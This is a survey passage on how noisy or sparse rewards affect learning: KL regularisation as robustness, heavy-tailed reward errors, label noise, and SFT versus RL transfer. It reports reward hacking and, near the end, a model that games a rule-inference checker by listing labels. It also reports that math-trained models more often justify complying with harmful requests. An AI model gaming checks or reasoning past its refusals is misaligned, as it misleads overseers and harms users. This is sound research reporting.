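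Park and colleagues attribute the gains partly to flatter solutions, whose loss changes less when the weights change slightly. Their measurements for the robot arm don't support this, because training on sparse rewards alone produced the flattest solutions on average but a policy that never succeeded.

The opposite order, dense and then sparse, failed completely on Park and colleagues' robot arm at all three switching times, but Luo and colleagues' robot arm did best in that order. Park and colleagues switched within the first quarter of training, perhaps before the arm could reach its target often enough to earn the sparse reward.

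None of this tests whether sparse rewards prepare a learner for more sparse rewards, because rewards were always denser in the second phase. Park and colleagues compare their method to Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats first explored a maze without food. Once food appeared, they did better than rats that had received it from the start. The rats that began without food also went from worse feedback to better.

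*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) comes closer to preparing a learner for sparse feedback, but, as with the attacked bandits, the feedback during training was better than the feedback later. It used dense rewards to train a system, on many variations of simulated robot tasks, to generate step-by-step rewards for another learner. On new variations, the system received only a signal of success. Within 4,000 steps, robots that learned from the generated rewards, together with a learned way of calculating advantages, succeeded more often than robots that learned from hand-designed dense rewards.

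### Persistence in animals and people

Animals rewarded for only some of their attempts usually keep trying for longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. It shows that sparse rewards can change later behaviour, but they make animals more persistent, not more accurate. The extra persistence helps if the rewards return but wastes effort if they don't.

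Slower recognition of the change could explain much of the effect. One failure is strong evidence that something has changed if every earlier attempt earned a reward, but if a random quarter of attempts did, ten failures in a row would still happen 5.6% of the time without any change. Similarly, after a sudden jump in the quantity it tracks, the noise-tuned learner in the calculation needs seven steps to close half of the gap, while the clean-tuned learner closes 99% in one step.

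People also persist, but they correct themselves. Schonfeld and Wisnia analysed the choices of 292 people between two options, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%, with the rates swapping periodically. After a swap, people's choices matched the feedback sooner than they matched the better option. This feedback–truth gap peaked within about five trials and closed over 15 to 20. In networks trained with 40% wrong labels, the corresponding gap between accuracy on the training labels and accuracy on new data kept growing.

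The tasks themselves may account for much of this contrast. The networks saw the same wrong labels repeatedly and could memorise them, while the people saw new outcomes on every trial. Schonfeld and Wisnia describe the gap as a shared measure and don't claim a shared mechanism. Their model has a fast process that follows feedback at rate *a* and a slow one that follows the truth at rate *b*. After a change of size Δ, the gap at time *t* is

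$$\text{gap}(t) = \Delta\left(e^{-bt} - e^{-at}\right)$$

If the fast rate is four times the slow one, the gap rises to 47% of Δ and then falls towards zero. This resembles the people's behaviour, but it doesn't explain a gap that keeps growing.

The study didn't give some people cleaner feedback first, so it can't show whether experience with noise made anyone better at handling it. A separate group of 25 people repeated an action about 80% to 83% of the time after a reward and 77% to 80% of the time after a loss. Giving little weight to a single outcome makes sense when feedback is noisy, but it also delays the response to a real change in which option is better.

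## Does regularising a policy protect it against errors in the reward?

Penalising a policy for moving away from a reference policy protects it against some errors in the reward. The penalty has the same effect as training against an adversary who can change the rewards within certain limits. The penalty and the reference policy set those limits, so a real verifier or reward model may make errors that fall outside them.

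### Robust reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. Robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best worst case over a set 𝓡 of possible rewards and a set 𝓟 of possible dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows an action:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R},\ p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

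Robust training aims to improve a policy's worst-case performance rather than its average over many environments. A policy that excels in nine environments and fails in the tenth may have the best average but a poor worst case. Many robust methods train a second network as an adversary, which adds computation and more settings to tune. A regulariser gives some of the same protection without a second network, though the protection is limited.

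### The adversary behind a KL penalty

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved the equivalence for a broad class of penalties. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which reward changes each penalty covers. For a single decision with a KL penalty of weight λ and a reference policy π₀, the regularised objective is

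$$W(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Now remove the penalty and let an adversary subtract Δ(*a*) from the reward for each action, subject to

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda} \le 1$$

Lowering one reward increases the sum, so the adversary has to raise another reward to stay within the limit. For any changes it may make,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left[\frac{\Delta(a)}{\lambda} - \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right] = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda}}{\pi(a)} \le \ln\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda} \le 0$$

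The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. It follows that the adversary can't reduce the expected reward by more than the KL penalty. It achieves exactly that reduction with

$$\Delta(a) = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The policy's worst-case reward is therefore *W*(π), and maximising the regularised objective is the same as maximising this worst-case reward. The adversary lowers the reward for actions that the policy takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises it for the others. In a task with many steps, the same limit applies separately in each state.

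### An example with two actions

Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy picks each half the time, and λ is 1. The best regularised policy gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(*a*)e^(*r*(*a*)/λ), or 0.731 and 0.269. The worst changes to the rewards are −0.380 for the first action, since ln(0.731/0.5) = 0.380, and +0.620 for the second. Both actions then have a reward of 0.620.

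The regularised objective has the same value, 0.731 minus a KL penalty of 0.111. The two rewards are equal because otherwise the policy could do better by shifting towards the action with the higher reward. The table compares this policy with two others.

| Policy | Reward if the rewards are correct | Worst case within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1 | 0.307 |
| Regularised (0.731, 0.269) | 0.731 | 0.620 |
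| Reference (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Because of the equivalence, the regularised policy is guaranteed to earn at least 0.620 under every reward function the adversary could choose. If the original rewards were right, it earns 0.731 instead of 1. The guarantee doesn't depend on detecting errors, and training doesn't show which errors are present.

### Errors outside the protected set

The guarantee no longer holds when the errors exceed the limit. If the true rewards in the example are 0 and 0.5, the regularised policy earns 0.134 and the reference policy earns 0.25, so training on the faulty reward has made the policy worse despite the penalty.

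For answers that make up a share *q* of the reference policy's attempts, the adversary can lower the reward by at most λ ln(1/*q*), where λ is the penalty weight. If λ is 0.05 and a trigger word appears in 5% of attempts, the limit is 0.15. A false positive overstates the reward by 1, so λ would have to be at least 0.33 to cover it. Even then, the guarantee would apply only if other rewards rose to compensate. If all of a verifier's errors are false positives, correcting them lowers some rewards and raises none, so the guarantee doesn't cover the true reward at any penalty weight.

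A heavier penalty protects against larger errors but holds the policy closer to the reference. With random errors and a positive J, the policy therefore falls short of the clean optimum, as in the earlier example of noisy training with a KL penalty. With a negative J, the penalty limits the damage. When the policy maximises the average reward minus the penalty, its odds of being right are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^(J/λ). If the reference is right half the time, λ is 0.25 and J is −0.1, the trained policy is right 40% of the time, down from 50% but well above zero.

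### Entropy and disturbed environments

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studied a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices. Apart from a constant, this is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. The constant changes the guarantee but not the best policy. In the two-action example, reward plus entropy comes to 1.313, which is more than the reward for either action. The corresponding adversary can only raise rewards, so the guarantee doesn't even cover the original reward function. The entropy version also seems to imply that more regularisation can make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues showed that stating the result with a uniform reference policy removes both oddities.

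Eysenbach and Levine also proved that entropy regularisation can protect a policy against changes in the dynamics. To protect performance on a reward *r*, the trainer applies the entropy bonus to a more pessimistic reward, which uses the logarithm of *r* and adds a term for how unpredictable the next state is. The resulting objective is a lower bound on the worst case over a set of changed dynamics, and this set grows with the policy's entropy. Computing the extra term generally requires knowledge of the dynamics.

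They tested entropy-regularised policies on simulated tasks, mostly by training in one environment and evaluating in a disturbed one.

| Task | Disturbance | Comparison | Result with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legged robots | Different body mass | A standard algorithm and two methods that train an adversary | At least competitive, with a large bonus |
| Pushing a puck | New obstacle | Standard training | More robust |
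| Pushing a puck | Puck displaced after 20 steps | Smaller entropy bonuses | Only the largest bonus withstood large displacements |
| Pressing a button | Button moved | Standard training | More robust |
| Inserting a peg | Hole moved to the worst position found | Standard training | Only this policy succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm; both failed beyond that |
| Four control tasks | Worst-case reward | A policy-gradient method and training against adversarial rewards | Only this method did well |

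The policies trained with the entropy bonus had learned several ways to do a task, so some still worked after the disturbance. The standard policy always pushed the puck along the same route and nearly always hit the new obstacle. In a navigation task, adding random noise to a standard policy's actions got the agent around a new obstacle but also into areas with a large penalty. The entropy-regularised policy moved precisely when it was near those areas and varied its route elsewhere.

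The reward test in the last row is nearly circular, because the worst-case reward for a policy is *r* − ln π, and its average is the reward plus entropy that the method maximised during training. In the other tests, the training reward was correct and the environment changed afterwards. Those tests are evidence that a finished policy can withstand disturbances, but they don't show that an entropy bonus helps a learner whose reward is wrong during training.

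A trainer who knows which errors are possible can choose a training reward whose protected set covers them. In a small test with five actions and five possible reward functions, Eysenbach and Levine searched for a training reward whose protected set contained all five functions. The resulting policy achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 56% for a policy based on each action's lowest possible reward and 60% for choosing at random.

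### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward model's scores may have no upper limit, so a single error can be very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

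The construction raises the probability of a reward above a threshold *t* to about 1/*t*, which adds at least about 1 to the average reward, whatever the threshold. The table gives the KL divergence this requires if the original probability of exceeding *t* is *t*⁻³ (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

| Threshold | New probability | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
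| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain adds almost nothing to the regularisation penalty. The policy behaves like the reference policy 99.99% of the time, so if true rewards are light-tailed, its average true reward hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

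The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. At a threshold of 10,000, the reference policy in the table produces the extreme reward once in a trillion attempts, so the learner would almost certainly never get the chance to reinforce it. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with a fixed penalty weight would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence.

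They also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. In one, the scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normally distributed, but the scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found only modest gains on text the Llama model would almost never write. Producing the best sequence in 1% of attempts would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out larger errors.

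Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. But errors in practice probably depend on the true reward. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for answers whose true reward is between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from those mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall under optimisation.

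A pass-or-fail verifier can't produce this failure because its reward never exceeds 1. Limiting the range of other rewards also prevents it, but can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many answers score close to the maximum when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

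### Tests in language models

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations of training on human preferences still used a KL penalty as of 2026, while many alternatives were introduced but were not used in later models.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the heavy-tail problem in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO. They made a small reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to a power of up to 10 and keeping the sign. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and 0.5 becomes 0.004, so the order of the answers stays the same but the extreme scores dominate. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

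Their remedy is a penalty based on Rényi divergence. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average ratio, so it penalises a very large increase in a rare answer's probability much more heavily. For the heavy tail in the table, the divergence rises from 2.4 at a threshold of 10 to 9.2 at 10,000, instead of shrinking towards zero. In the experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the two reward models in closer agreement. Part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty, because Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence and all the runs gave the penalty the same weight. Zhang and colleagues also note that common reward models appear to have light tails on ordinary prompts, so they had to create the heavy ones.

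Other recent work changes the reward model or the training updates. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared policies trained with and without a KL penalty. The penalty greatly improved the policy's win rate against human answers when the reward model was an ordinary one, but a policy trained with a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic resisted reward hacking without any penalty. In that experiment, the KL penalty therefore mainly compensated for a reward model that overrated some answers.

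*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients. Across three repetitions of the whole training process with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty when the reward model was weak. A KL penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, regardless of how accurate the reward model is for the new policy. The gradient penalty may have done better by keeping the policy where the reward model was more accurate. In one test, a strong gradient penalty made up for a weak reward model in this way.

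*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes closer to choosing directly which reward errors to protect against. For each answer, it calculates the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would flip the sign of the advantage, and uses this margin to reweight the answers during training. In its experiments, the method prevented reward hacking and raised the true reward. It protects against errors that a slightly different reward model would make, which is a more plausible description of a reward model's mistakes than the set of errors implied by a KL penalty. It wouldn't protect against a mistake that all similar reward models share.

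## Do models trained on noisy or sparse signals hold up when conditions change?

A model that has memorised wrong labels can become less accurate on unfamiliar data even as it improves on familiar data. Reinforcement learning with sparse rewards often transfers to new versions of a task better than supervised fine-tuning, but varied data and training on the model's own attempts explain the advantage better than sparsity does. The experiments that found good transfer used mostly accurate rewards. One model trained on noisy rewards lost 30 points on a test outside its training task.

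### Accuracy on the wrong line

Models that do better on data like their training data usually also do better on data from elsewhere, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise can reverse this pattern. In their experiments, this happened when models fitted the wrong labels completely and the inputs had many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the correct label.

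A hypothetical linear classifier for medical scans shows the mechanism. One feature of each scan, the signal, is +1 for diseased patients and −1 for healthy ones. The scanner also leaves a speck on every scan, at one of 10,000 places. Each place is a nuisance feature, equal to 1 if the speck is there and 0 otherwise. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts disease if the total is positive.

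With correct labels, a weight of 1 on the signal and 0 on everything else fits all the training scans. If some diseased scans are mislabeled "healthy", the signal can't account for those labels, because it is the same for every diseased patient. But if each training scan has its speck in a different place, the classifier can fit a wrong label by giving that scan's speck a weight of −2, which makes the scan's total 1 − 2 = −1.

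With 40 wrong labels, these weights do almost no harm on new scans from the same scanner, because only 0.4% of those scans have a speck in one of the 40 places. But if a new scanner adds a faint haze that raises the value at every place by 0.02, the total changes by 40 × (−2) × 0.02 = −1.6, and the classifier labels diseased patients as healthy.

| Training scans | Wrong labels | Diseased patient's total, old scanner | Diseased patient's total, new scanner |
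|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 500 | 20 (4%) | +1 | +0.2 |
| 1,000 | 40 (4%) | +1 | −0.6 |

More data at the same error rate makes the failure worse, because each additional wrong label adds another harmful weight.

The haze does so much damage because all the errors go in the same direction. If equally many healthy scans had the label "diseased", the classifier would need equally many weights of +2, and an even haze would cancel out. The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues therefore requires the shift to point against the weights on average. Suppose the classifier uses *s* nuisance features whose weights have sizes between τ and *M*. Let γ be the average drop in the total per unit of nuisance weight, σ the standard deviation of the shift in each feature, and *C* the highest total before the shift. If *C* is at most τγ*s*, the shift turns a positive prediction negative with a probability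 of at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{s\,(\tau\gamma - C/s)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

In the example with 40 wrong labels, τ and *M* are 2, γ is 0.02 and *C* is 1. If the haze varies independently from place to place with a standard deviation of 0.02, the formula gives at least 94%.

The experiments are consistent with this account. In a simulation with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, more training data always raised accuracy on familiar data. It also raised accuracy on shifted data when the labels had no noise, but lowered it when the labels were noisy.

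Sanyal and colleagues also trained more than 400 networks to classify satellite images in which the label was correlated with the region, and corrupted each label with a probability of 50%. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher accuracy on familiar images tended to have lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Among networks that didn't fit every label, because of early stopping, regularisation or a smaller size, the two accuracies had their usual positive relationship, though a weaker one. The reversal therefore seems to depend more on memorising the wrong labels than on training with them.

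The noisy pretraining labels described earlier had a similar but milder effect. All these results come from linear models and image networks. A language model that sees most of its data once may be less likely to memorise errors, but fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset many times.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Failures on unfamiliar inputs are less dangerous if a detector can flag those inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 image classifiers on clean or noisy labels and applied 20 detectors to each. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one (50% by chance). With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5%.

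The table shows the best AUROC, in percent, that three detectors reached with any of the CIFAR-10 classifiers. Human errors come from real annotators, and uniform errors are random flips.

| What the detector uses | Clean labels | 9% human errors | 9% uniform errors | 40% human errors | 40% uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted class | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 80.1 |
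| Distance to the nearest training images | 93.6 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| Correlations between features | 94.5 | 89.5 | 90.7 | 88.6 | 88.0 |

Most detectors struggle to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier's accuracy is *a*, the overall AUROC is

$$a\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two values cover the familiar images it classifies correctly and incorrectly. Suppose these values are 95% and 50%. At an accuracy of 95%, the overall AUROC is 92.8%. If label noise lowers accuracy to 70%, it falls to 81.5%, even though neither value has changed.

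Accuracy doesn't explain the whole effect. At the same noise rate, human errors, class-conditional errors and uniform errors led to similar accuracy, but uniform errors generally harmed detection most. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that when errors are concentrated in certain classes or images, the classifier can remain confident about the others, while uniform errors lower its confidence everywhere. Uniform noise is the easiest kind to correct when the goal is accuracy, so a test of accuracy alone could miss the damage it does to detection.

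Detectors based on distances between features worked best with noisy labels, and early stopping helped almost all detectors. Even with ImageNet pretraining, more label noise made detection worse in tests with bird species and aircraft models that weren't in the classifier's training data.

### New rules for a familiar task

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to copy example answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared how well Llama-3.2-Vision-11B adapted to new rules after SFT and after reinforcement learning.

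In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model used compass directions during training and directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt stated the rules each time. The table shows success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation under the new rules, in percent.

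| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning also did better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the task's appearance changed. Training on black cards with reinforcement learning raised the success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while training with SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

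After each answer in these experiments, the verifier returned a written comment as well as a reward, and the model could try again. In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning with up to ten rounds of checking raised performance under the new rules by 6.0 points. The sparsest version, with one round and the same amount of computation, raised it least, by 0.5 points. More rounds also give the model more chances to succeed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

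Reinforcement learning also depended on earlier SFT. Without SFT, the model wrote rambling answers that the verifier couldn't grade, and every run failed. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the new rules.

### Varied data

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of SFT's failure to repetitive prompts. They reproduced the failure on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every training prompt had given the same instructions, so the models could learn to ignore them. To test this, they gave the models new instructions but graded them by the old ones. In Sokoban, for instance, the prompt asked for moves as numbers, but only "up", "down", "left" and "right" counted. The models did nearly as well as on the original task, so they could still solve the puzzles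 but were ignoring the new instructions.

Varying the names of the moves and the values of the face cards during training largely fixed this. Including worked reasoning in the example answers helped with harder puzzles. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. But the worked reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had already trained with reinforcement learning on each task, so the dense labels passed on what that model had learned from rewards.

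SFT can also seem to generalize poorly because training stops too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was better at mathematics, but it had improved little at programming and science and was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond.

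Repetition was part of the reason. With the number and size of updates held equal, eight passes over about 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over all the problems gave 46.8%. This benefit may depend on correct solutions, since repetition also helps a network memorise errors. When Ren and colleagues trained on human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, the programming score fell to 20.4%. Model size also mattered, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse even with the checked solutions.

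The two methods also often train on different amounts of data. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem trains on eight times as many solutions as SFT with one solution per problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other sets of reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, but SFT on about 138,000 solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had used, did about as well as reinforcement learning. SFT on a mixture of 90% solutions from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model did better still.

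About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions had wrong final answers, and including them improved transfer, perhaps because many of their steps were still correct.

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to variety. They used a language model to label the methods in the solutions and found 138, many of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used those methods more often in other subjects. They also proved, for a simplified transformer, that reinforcement learning gives every correct method equal weight while SFT neglects rare ones. But the proof uses the exact expected reward, so it leaves out the problem of finding rare successes. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the training examples to try to close the gap between SFT and RL in vision-language models.

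Some of the differences are probably due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training and 45.7% after reinforcement learning. After SFT on one solution per problem from the larger model, it scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the grader probably couldn't parse most of the answers.

### Training on the model's own attempts

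In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on new tasks with SFT or GRPO and measured how much performance they lost on old ones. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, GRPO preserved old skills better, even without a KL penalty.

They studied the reason with images of digits. A network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the network assigns a probability of 60% to "4", 19% to "2", 1% to "8" and 20% to "7". Keeping only the correct answers removes "7" and scales the others up to 75%, 23.75% and 1.25%. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the original ones is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. If SFT instead trains the network to answer "8" every time, the divergence is ln(1/0.01) = 4.6. Both policies are always right, but SFT has changed the network's answers much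 more.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the perfect policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. In their experiments, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the trained policy to the starting one. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in language models.

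One experiment on science questions tested what kept the policy close to the original model by varying who wrote the answers and whether the model also learned from wrong ones. Models trained on their own answers forgot little, and models trained on answers from elsewhere forgot more, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

In the digit experiment, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's original answers. Dense labels can therefore preserve old skills better than a sparse reward.

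Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused considerable forgetting. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass greatly reduced forgetting, so the data doesn't have to come from the latest version of the model at every update.

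Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause less forgetting than SFT. In a simulation where the policy could represent only one cluster of answers, the objective that corresponds to reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than the one that corresponds to SFT. It caused less forgetting when the policy could represent two clusters.

Together, these studies show that sparse feedback isn't necessary for good transfer or for preserving old skills, since SFT can achieve both with suitable data. A direct test of whether sparse feedback helps would involve training a model on its own attempts throughout and varying only how densely they are graded. On-policy distillation makes this possible, but the teacher would have to be as accurate as the sparse verifier.

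### From checkable tasks to loosely judged ones

Unlike programming and science tests, writing and advice usually have no right answers. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Huan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved performance outside reasoning tasks, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often reduced it.

Ren and colleagues tested models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, and used a reward model to score the answers. They also measured how well the models followed explicit instructions. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on different data. Countdown is an arithmetic game similar to the card game.

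| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | Following instructions (%) | Open-ended answers (reward score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| Mathematics without the long reasoning | 17.0 | 71.7 | 2.11 |
| Mathematics, human-written solutions | 14.0 | 52.8 | −0.45 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7 | 61.3 | 1.36 |

Training on mathematics can clearly improve open-ended answers, but mathematical skill doesn't seem to be the main reason. Removing the long reasoning eliminated almost all the gain on AIME but produced the best open-ended answers. The solutions came from Qwen3-32B, and the base model had no previous instruction training, so it may mainly have learned to write clear, complete answers. The reward model may also favour that style.

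These results come from SFT. In a comparison with GRPO that used the same problems and number of updates, SFT did better on reasoning tests, but the results on general abilities were mixed. AlpacaEval's requests are also mostly short, so a higher score is weak evidence of how well a model handles long writing, advice with lasting consequences or open research.

Ren and colleagues studied another loosely judged task, refusing harmful requests. They found that training on mathematics with long reasoning made models much more likely to comply, while training on the same problems without long reasoning had a smaller effect. Models often justified complying, for example by calling a request educational. Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with long reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training. The researchers suggest that the models had learned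 to look for ways around obstacles, including their own refusals. If so, a skill learned from mathematics did transfer to this task, with harmful results.

A reliable check can also reward a method that won't transfer. Gupta and Joshi describe logic problems in which the model had to infer a rule, but the checker tested only the labels that the rule should produce. On up to 74% of the hard problems, one model trained with RLVR listed the labels instead of finding a rule, a strategy that would be useless to someone who wanted an explanation.

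Training directly on subjects other than mathematics avoids the need for transfer, but the feedback is worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. In open-ended writing, a judge can apply the wrong criteria, and may then reward poor work despite following them perfectly.

### Losses after noisy rewards

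Most experiments on transfer and forgetting used tasks that a program could check fairly reliably, so they don't show whether the benefits persist when the verifier is noisy. A result from Cai and colleagues, reported by Gupta and Joshi, suggests that they may not. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after mathematics-focused training with noisy rewards and no correction.

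This seems to conflict with the finding that reinforcement learning forgets little. One possible explanation is that wrong verdicts move the policy without improving it. If forgetting depends on how far the policy moves, as in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, a noisy run could forget more than a clean one for every point it gains on the new task. The model might also have kept its knowledge but stopped giving answers in a format the test could grade, as probably happened on MMLU-Pro. A single score can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing clean and noisy runs by their KL divergence from the starting policy, and checking the format of their answers, would help.
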